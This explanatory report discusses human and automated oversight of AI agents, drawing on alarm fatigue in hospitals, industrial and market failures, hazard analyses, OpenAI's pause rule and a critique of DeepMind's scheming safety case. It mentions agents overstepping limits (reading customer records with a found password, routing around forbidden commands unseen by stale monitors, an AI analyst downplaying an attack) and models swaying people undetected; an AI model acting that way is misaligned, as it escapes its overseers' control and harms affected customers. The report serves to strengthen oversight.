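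Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers monitor an automated system in a flight simulation. The volunteers missed many of the system's failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel, but few when monitoring was their only job. They also missed more failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

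Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices, and practice did not remove it. They also found that automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, so a second reviewer who sees the same all-clear may not help much.

A security engineer who handles monitor alerts between other duties works under these conditions. Under them, a more reliable monitor can also make its reviewer less useful. Suppose a monitor misses 20% of problems and an attentive reviewer catches half of those by other means, so that 10% get through. A new monitor then replaces it and misses only 5%. If the reviewer stayed as attentive, 2.5% of problems would get through. If the reviewer relaxed and caught only a tenth of the misses, 4.5% would. The new monitor would still be worth having, but tests of the monitor alone would exaggerate the improvement.

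Complacency grows when automation is usually right. Alarm fatigue, which hospitals know well, grows when it is usually wrong.

### Two and a half million alarms in a month

Patient monitors in intensive care raise an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or the heart's rhythm seems to change. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. In 31 days, the monitors for 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day, about one every eight minutes. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* notes that a nurse is often responsible for several patients and has to choose between alarms that sound together.

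Four nurse researchers examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, not all of them dangerous, and judged 88.8% of the alarms false. One patient produced 45% of the alarms, but even if all of those were false, about 80% of the rest were too. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites other research in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms were false.

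Many of these false alarms came from relying on too little information about the patient. The monitors recorded the heart's electrical activity through seven leads, each giving a different view of the heart, but the bedside screen showed only two. Brushing one's teeth could disturb six leads in a way that looked like a dangerous rhythm, while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. The patient with the most alarms had a weak signal in some leads, but the alarm software failed to use another lead with an adequate signal. When the software wrongly reported that a heart had stopped, at least one lead showed a heartbeat 91% of the time.

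The machine already contained the information needed to classify most of the alarms. The researchers could classify 94% of them from the seven ECG leads alone, without blood pressure or oxygen readings. Using more of that information would have reduced false alarms as well as missed problems, and the same reasoning supports giving an AI monitor more of the transcript.

A true alarm can still be useless. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal. After leaving out one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the researchers counted 168 true cases. Only 12, all life-threatening, lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. A nurse who responded to every ventricular tachycardia alarm would have found about one of these emergencies per 320 alarms.

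Other alarms were left over from a treatment that doctors had abandoned. A third of all the alarms in the study were for extra heartbeats that doctors once treated with drugs. In 1989 a large trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. Doctors stopped treating the extra beats, but the alarms were still in use 24 years later. Removing them altogether carries a risk, because in patients taking certain drugs the same beats can be a warning sign of a lethal rhythm.

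Nurses also often left the default settings in place, whether or not they suited the patient. One patient with a long-standing irregular heartbeat had a pulse of 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130, and set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The nurse could have raised the limit. Drew and colleagues blame the equipment too, and suggest that the monitor should offer a new limit when the same alarm keeps repeating.

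The study counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. Evidence of harm comes from other sources, including a widely reported death in 2010. A monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and none of the staff on duty remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. A nurse's own exposure to alarms may not fully explain fatigue. In a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, though a sample that small could miss a moderate difference.

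In 2014 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, made safer alarm systems a national goal. The San Francisco hospital expected to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month by turning the alarm for one harmless rhythm into a silent message. Another hospital instead gave that rhythm the loudest alarm, so that nurses would see each episode as it happened. Delaying alarms also helps, because many readings return to normal by themselves. One analysis of old data suggested that waiting 15 seconds instead of five could cut alarms by 70%, but it did not examine what happened to the patients.

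The 30-second limit shows the risk of such remedies. Waiting 30 seconds before sounding an alarm would have eliminated nearly all the tachycardia alarms and still caught every emergency in the study, but staff would have been alerted half a minute later to patients whose hearts were failing. The hospital's head of cardiac electrophysiology preferred a ten-second delay.

### The refinery at Milford Haven

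On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and lightning started a fire. About five hours later, 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, staff had been pumping flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid filled the vessel and overflowed through the pressure relief system into pipework for burning off waste gas, where a pipe failed.

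In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the control system raised 275 alarms for two operators, or about one every two and a half seconds. The operators needed to know that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it, but they couldn't learn this from any single alarm, because each one indicated a condition at one point in the plant. HSE found that the screens gave no adequate overview of the process. A display comparing the flow in with the flow out would have shown the problem even while the valve's indicator was wrong.

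The alarms were one of several causes. HSE also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

Industry responded partly by setting limits on how many alarms an operator should face. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association published guidance that became a common reference. Under this guidance, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable in normal running, and up to ten alarms are manageable in the first ten minutes after a major upset. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, similarly concludes that a plant should have no more alarms than its operator can effectively monitor, and that the required response to each should be written down.

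By that guidance, a nurse watching a single bed in San Francisco already had more audible alarms than a plant operator should. Anthropic's human reviewers received about 50 cases a week in August, well below the 240 that one alarm every ten minutes would allow in a 40-hour week. However, reviewing a case drawn from long transcripts takes far more time than responding to a pressure alarm. The number of cases was low because automated filtering came first, and limiting alarms can make a control room calmer by hiding real problems.

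Fewer alarms would not have revealed the imbalance at Milford Haven. They could have helped the operators reach the shut valve sooner only if one of the remaining signals had pointed to it. The investigators therefore also recommended displays that summarise the whole process, including how much material enters and leaves. For AI agents, the nearest equivalents are the counter on an overloaded server and the program that compares every contacted address with a list of approved targets. Such checks are rare because few properties of agents' work have to balance the way flow into and out of a vessel does.

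### The market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, was at one point down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. It recovered most of its sudden fall within about 20 minutes. During the fall and recovery, shares in some well-known companies sold for a cent, and others for $100,000.

Two regulators shared responsibility. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date for a price agreed now. Their staff took nearly five months to publish a full account. They concluded that one investment firm had used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, when traders were already nervous. The program set its selling pace by recent trading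 volume, regardless of price. As other firms' computers bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, volume rose, so the program sold faster. Falling futures prices then pulled down share prices.

Share trading was spread over many exchanges and private venues. Each firm could see its own orders, and each exchange could see the orders it received, but nobody held a combined record. The program was following its instructions, and a fast trader that stopped buying in a falling market was managing its own risk. These decisions were sensible individually but reinforced one another, and to see how, investigators had to collect and match the venues' records.

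In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail, a database that tracks every order for shares and share options from the moment a customer places it. Firms began reporting to it in 2020, a decade after the crash. They generally have until the next morning to report, so the data arrives too late to help anyone stop a crash, though investigators can use it to reconstruct one. The database also leaves out the futures market, where the large sale took place.

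Simpler safeguards came much sooner. During the crash, the futures exchange's automatic controls paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. Within weeks, the stock exchanges started to introduce similar pauses for individual shares. An exchange can pause trading without knowing why a price is falling. Similarly, a company can halt a group of agent runs when some total, such as requests to one server, rises abnormally fast, and work out the reason afterwards.

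A combined record would not have settled everything. In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the futures market by placing large orders he intended to cancel, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash. The regulators' account of 2010 had not identified him, and people still dispute how much he mattered. His orders had all gone through one futures exchange, which already had a record of them. In AI monitoring terms, the missing audit trail was mostly a coverage gap for the regulators, while the failure to recognise what Sarao's orders meant was an understanding gap.

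### Alarms that can read and explain

A hospital alarm only compares a number with a limit, whereas an AI monitor can read the instructions an agent received, recognise that an unusual command is part of the job, and explain why it flagged another. With the patient's notes, it could have learned that a pulse of 133 was normal for that patient, and it could have combined 211 alarms an hour into one message suggesting a new limit. At Milford Haven, a model reading all the instruments might have reported that a vessel was filling although its outlet was supposedly open. The false-alarm figures from hospitals therefore don't predict how AI monitors will perform.

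Explanations take time to read, however. If each of the 187 audible alarms at one bed came with a 100-word explanation, reading them all would take 75 minutes a day. Explanations can also mislead. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research in which information from AI systems confused some users and led others to rely on the systems too much. In the Hugging Face investigation, an AI analyst gave a fluent reason for treating an attack as less serious than it was, and a tired reviewer might have accepted it. Heart monitors can raise thousands of false alarms, but they don't produce arguments for dismissing a true one.

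Threshold alarms are also easier to learn. An experienced nurse may discover that a certain alarm sounds whenever a patient brushes his teeth. If no alarm sounds, an engineer can state exactly what that means, such as that the pulse is below 130 or the pressure is under its limit. When an AI monitor passes a transcript, the reviewer knows only that a model judged it acceptable. The model might have judged differently if the agent had described its work in other words.

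## Organising human oversight

Even an alarm that a person understands is useful only if somebody has the job and the authority to act on it. A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the company did not act in time to prevent the attack. A company that wants people to oversee its agents has to decide who watches, what they see, how long they may take and who can stop the work.

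### Hazard methods from aviation and nuclear power

Airlines, nuclear plants and chemical works have long experience of accidents in which every part worked but the combination was dangerous. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies three methods from such industries to AI agents that write code inside the company that developed them. The group includes researchers from the University of Oxford and from SaferAI, which works on managing AI risks. They studied a generic developer, based on laws and on what companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

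One of the methods, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what. Here, a safety team can stop an agent, an engineer can instruct it, and the agent can change the company's code. For each command in the diagram, the analysts ask whether harm could follow if:

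- nobody gives the command
- somebody gives it in the wrong circumstances
- it comes too early, too late or out of order
- it ends too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, they work out how each of these could happen. For example, the safety team's command to stop an agent might come too late because the warning sat in a queue or the team saw the danger but had to wait for approval. Both are response gaps that involve no broken part or careless person.

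Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help generate about 250 such scenarios, which they reduced to around 30 types. They also list eight hazardous conditions. One of these, present in most large monitoring systems, is that only automated components filter the information before it reaches a person. They propose giving people access to the unfiltered records. At Anthropic, a reviewer who saw only the 50 or so cases that reached people each week could not know what the filters had dropped, but one who also read a few discarded transcripts might notice a pattern.

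### Duties without a named owner

Another of the methods, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, checks a written plan for missing pieces. Each control in the plan needs somebody to exercise it and some way for that person to learn whether it worked. Carlucci and colleagues found that companies describe their monitors, sandboxes and code reviews in detail, but they found no named owner for four duties:

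- keeping the rules on what agents may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of AI, and summarising it every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model that the company no longer trusts
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, requires the risk assessments, the summaries and the incident reports, so outsiders should be able to find out who is responsible for them. The analysis also found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before a full audit, but none responsible for withdrawing it. That finding may overstate the problem, because in the paper's own list of controls the same safety executive decides whether to authorise or restrict deployment.

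Companies may well have people responsible for these duties without naming them publicly. Naming them takes little effort and mainly addresses response gaps, since staff who see a problem know whom to call. It does less to improve understanding: the leaders who handled OpenAI's outage on 5 July had authority but did not know about the message board.

### Outdated monitors and anchored reviewers

Analysts use the remaining method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, to look for problems that arise from ordinary work when nothing has failed. They describe each activity and what it depends on, then ask what happens if several activities vary in the same direction at once. Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities, including writing code with an agent, reviewing the code and setting company policy.

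Monitors can become out of date as soon as a company changes the model they watch. Suppose the old model tended to keep retrying a forbidden command, and engineers tuned the monitor to notice repeated failures. A new model that finds another route without failing repeatedly would set off fewer alarms, and the team might mistake this for better behaviour. To avoid this, the company would have to test its monitors on the new model and restrict what the model may do until the monitors are ready, so engineers eager to use it would have to wait.

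Monitoring can also weaken gradually. Staff delete rules that have never caught anything, grant exceptions that nobody withdraws, and keep the same number of reviewers while agents write more code. Each decision may be reasonable, but the same policies shape the agents' permissions, the code review and the monitors, so all three can weaken together, which is another form of common-cause failure.

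Carlucci and colleagues also point out that a monitor reading transcripts after a session may report a problem only after reviewers have accepted the code. Companies have since partly dealt with this. By August, Anthropic's online monitor was checking every action by the company's internal agents before the action ran.

The analysis identifies a different problem in the review itself. An agent usually submits its code with an explanation, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it. In the earlier example of the two archives, the agent might explain that it deleted a redundant backup after confirming that another copy existed. The reviewer would look for the confirmation, find it and approve the deletion. Carlucci and colleagues expect this to affect careful reviewers too, because haste doesn't cause it.

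One remedy is for reviewers to write down what they think the changes do before they open the explanation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of commitment for decisions about agents generally. This makes reviews take longer, and explanations often contain facts that a reviewer needs, so a company might use it only for sensitive code.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from documents describing how companies intend to operate and did not observe anyone at work. They present the hazards as candidates for companies to check, and say other analysts would probably produce a different list. Companies could test the claim about gradual weakening by tracking how long it takes to act on an alert, how many exceptions are in force and how old they are, and how much agent-written code each reviewer handles.

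### OpenAI's 30-minute limit

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI linked its monitors to automated alerts that page researchers and security engineers when a model's actions appear misaligned or dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the alert should go out within 30 minutes of detection, so up to an hour could pass between detection and pause.

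Under this rule, responders need a reason to let the work continue, whereas previously they could wait for a reason to stop it. This helps because pausing an agent takes less understanding than working out what it is doing. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. because agents are writing notes on a package server can pause them before finding out why. The rule therefore shortens response gaps and limits the damage from understanding gaps.

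Alerting human responders works only if the monitor has recognised enough to give the alert the highest rating. Responders could also dismiss a real alarm too quickly. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 7,500 words in half an hour, which is about 0.5% of a two-million-token transcript like some of those from July. Responders will therefore have to rely mostly on the monitor's summary and on what they already know about the test.

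OpenAI says it has also set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. In its announcement, OpenAI does not say which roles hold those powers.

Deciding to restart a system takes more understanding than deciding to stop it. In early July, OpenAI resumed testing after engineers repaired the server, although the agents' behaviour had not changed. If a rule had required someone to explain in writing why the agents had overloaded the server, the leaders might have learned of the late May sighting.

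### When to shut agents down automatically

For some failures, an hour is too long to wait for a person to respond. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, where a faulty software update in 2012 sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. OpenAI eventually aims to have its systems shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

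Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many alarms are false. If a person would eventually make the right decision, an automatic shutdown is better than waiting when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the alarm is real, H is the extra harm done while waiting for a person, and C is the cost of a needless shutdown. If waiting an hour allows another $2 million of damage and a needless shutdown costs $50,000, automatic shutdown costs less on average than waiting when more than about 2.4% of alarms, or one in 41, are real.

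In the earlier illustration, fewer than 1% of the first monitor's alarms were real. If that monitor triggered shutdowns automatically, it would stop about 10,000 harmless runs a day, at a cost of $500 million. But if a second monitor's errors were independent of the first's, 90% of the alarms that both monitors raised would be real, and automatic shutdown would clearly be worth it. A company can therefore use automatic shutdown without a perfect monitor, as long as the shutdown isn't triggered by a first filter that engineers have deliberately made oversensitive.

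How much is lost also depends on what the company halts. Halting one agent that can restart from a saved copy may waste a few minutes of computing, while halting a large training run may waste the work of many people. A company can therefore halt such an agent on weaker evidence than it would need to halt a training run.

Stopping an agent can itself cause damage. Carlucci and colleagues describe an agent being shut down after it has deleted old data but before it has written the replacement. A stopped agent might also leave a shared database locked, or leave programs it started still running. Repeated shutdowns over false alarms could make staff less willing to obey the next shutdown order. Blocking a command before it runs, or freezing an agent so that it can resume later, avoids some of these problems.

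Automatic shutdown removes the delay of waiting for a person to respond, but only when the monitor has detected the problem. People still have to find out what happened before they restart the work.

### One alert under three designs

Suppose a monitor flags an agent that was testing a company's payment software. To get realistic test data, the agent used a password it had found in a shared folder to read 20 customer records. Its transcript does not show that another agent put the password there, that 11 more agents have used it this week, or that the payments team banned customer data from tests in the spring.

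If the company puts single alerts in a queue, the case goes to whichever reviewer is free. She sees that the agent read only a few records and sent nothing outside the company. After ten minutes, she records a minor breach and asks the agent's owner to delete the data. If the other 11 cases go to different reviewers, each may make the same sensible decision. The queue gets clear cases to a person quickly, but each reviewer has no more information about the wider event than the monitor had.

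A standing team would follow the payments system for months. Its members would know about the ban and remember a similar alert from Tuesday, so one of them would search the folder and find out who left the password. The team would then pause all 12 runs and change the password. This design is the most direct remedy for an understanding gap because people learn one system well and keep track of events between alerts.

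Human oversight is also expensive to staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If each person on duty followed 500 agents, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would need 60 people on duty at a time, or about 250 staff. Nobody can read the work of 500 agents, so the team would rely on summaries and simple counters. The team might also get used to a warning that had been harmless before, which Carlucci and colleagues list as a cause of failure. A payments team might not notice that another department was using the same password.

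Outside investigators would arrive later, perhaps after a customer complained. With access to the company's records, they could ask why the password worked, whether it had appeared elsewhere and who had known. They might find that the standing team had seen agents share passwords since May and had come to think it was normal. Investigators can expose coverage gaps and misunderstandings that insiders share, but they usually arrive too late to stop the event.

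Outside reviews also take time and depend on what the company lets reviewers see. The six people who worked on the review by Barrett and colleagues spent a combined total of about four months of full-time work on it, without access to Google DeepMind's internal records. Carlucci and colleagues propose a more regular arrangement, in which a designated auditor, such as a government AI safety institute, receives full operating data in confidence and the public sees totals. An auditor who saw the number of exceptions rising could raise the matter before anything went wrong.

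A company could combine the three designs by sending routine alerts to a queue, passing any that involve passwords or other agents to a standing team, and letting outsiders check a sample of both groups' decisions. No one has published a comparison of the three designs on the same alerts. A company could compare them by planting 12 linked cases among the alerts and seeing which group finds the link.

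### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

A standing team is useful only while its members can still judge the work. Mitchell and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents erodes this ability. They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare cases when they have to step in.

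People keep the skills that oversight needs by doing the task themselves, and they get little of that practice from approving an agent's requests. Mitchell and colleagues add that approval fatigue could also affect the agents. If developers treat hasty approvals as a sign of success and train models on them, the models may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim, which would encourage more hasty approvals.

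They ask developers to build in some useful delay, for example by requiring explicit verification before a consequential action or by grouping related actions for a single review. They ask employers to:

- have reviewers regularly do the work without AI
- schedule breaks, and rotate people between tasks
- choose reviewers who do not benefit when the work passes
- plant known errors in agents' work to see whether reviewers catch them.

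Breaks and rotation don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired. But rotation conflicts with the purpose of a standing team, because people who move every few weeks never learn the payments system. Rotating them between reviewing and unassisted work on the same system would preserve more of their knowledge. Employers could also measure how quickly reviewers approve requests, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure.

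Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions, and because agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This argument is only partly convincing, since the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had already adapted by agreeing plans beforehand and splitting up large jobs, although some of their other shortcuts were riskier.

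Another objection is that better explanations and logs would be enough. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but note that explanations can be wrong and can anchor the reader, and that no screen design can relieve a reviewer's exhaustion. They also address the objection that better-behaved models will make oversight unnecessary, replying that nobody has shown this yet and that training on people's preferences can reward agreeable answers over correct ones.

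The evidence for lasting loss of skill is still early, and some of it comes from tasks such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues present the effect on training as a possibility, and focus mainly on people who supervise an agent while using it for their own work. A full-time reviewer gets plenty of practice at reviewing, but may gradually become less familiar with the programming or banking that the agents now do.

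### Oversight assumed in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In one safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The company reasoned that a model would need to understand its own situation and be as stealthy as the most skilled people to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable enough.

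The safety case bases the required level of stealth on a comparison with employees. If ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so. Barrett and colleagues object that the safety case never shows that ordinary oversight is this effective. It does not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or how they would stop the model.

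Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples in which ordinary controls failed. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. Knight Capital's loss is a weaker example because it falls below their $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both events were accidents, so they do not show how often a saboteur would succeed, but they do show that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and do great damage without any stealth.

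AI systems are also harder to oversee than employees because they work faster, copies of a model share the same flaws, and the systems together can produce more than people can review. Barrett and colleagues report that in Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

Google DeepMind had acknowledged several of these weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. Their review is not fully independent of the hazard analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, because Fillingham and James Walpole worked on both.

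The objection applies to any company that lists human review among its safeguards. Barrett and colleagues want developers to give reviewers examples of monitor outputs, failures and near misses. They also want evidence that the controls were running where the argument relies on them. In July, OpenAI's monitors were not running where the argument relied on them.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design systems it classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the requirements, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the system's output. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse that output.

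These duties do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as education and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

Many agents will remain outside Article 14 even then. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that assesses whether individuals can repay a loan would normally be covered, while one that writes code inside an AI company normally would not. They also argue that the oversight rules poorly suit systems built to work largely without people. Article 14 requires oversight to suit a system's autonomy and risks, which leaves room for stricter arrangements, but does not specify them.

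People who can override an AI system also need enough information to know when they should. Suppose a loan officer has the legal power to override any decision an AI agent makes, and the agent rejects 40 applicants, each for a plausible reason. If most of them come from one district, the agent may be discriminating. But an officer who reviews one file at a time would not see this pattern, so she would have no reason to override any of the decisions.

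The Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, argues that such rules assume a stable relationship between people's competence and what machines can do. It cites flight-simulator studies in which error rates reached about 55% even though the information needed to catch the mistake was available. It recommends that the law require overseers to demonstrate that they can override a system. A good test for the loan officer would include a set of files whose pattern is visible only when she compares them.

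### Tested arrangements and proposals

Companies already use some of these arrangements, but that does not show that they work. The table lists what each one requires people to do and what evidence there is for it.

| Arrangement | What it asks of people | Main gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owners | Take responsibility for pausing, restarting and reporting | Response | Proposal based on published documents |
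| 30-minute limit | Rule out a false alarm or pause the work | Response | In use at OpenAI, with no published comparison |
| Automatic shutdown | Investigate before restarting | Response | A goal at OpenAI; stock exchanges use similar pauses |
| Retesting monitors for each new model | Delay full use of the model | Understanding | Follows from a hazard analysis that nobody has tested in practice |
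| Judging before reading the explanation | Spend longer on each review | Understanding | Research on other AI advice, not on agents' transcripts |
| Standing team | Follow one system for months | Understanding | No published comparison with a queue |
| Outside investigators | Examine records and question insiders | Coverage and understanding | Found unmonitored traffic at OpenAI |
| Planted errors | Find known mistakes among real work | Understanding | Established in airport screening; a proposal for reviewers of agents |

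The time limit would be the easiest to test. A company could stage a severe alert at an unannounced hour and record when somebody answered the page, when they made a decision and when the agents stopped. If responders met the limit in 20 out of 20 drills, the true failure rate would probably be below 14%. The drills would have to include nights and weekends, because response times during office hours would be a poor guide to those at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

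Testing whether responders understand an incident is harder, because they can pass a drill by pausing everything. The company could ask them afterwards what the agents were doing, whether other runs were involved and what would have to change before a restart. It could compare their answers with the facts it had planted in the drill.
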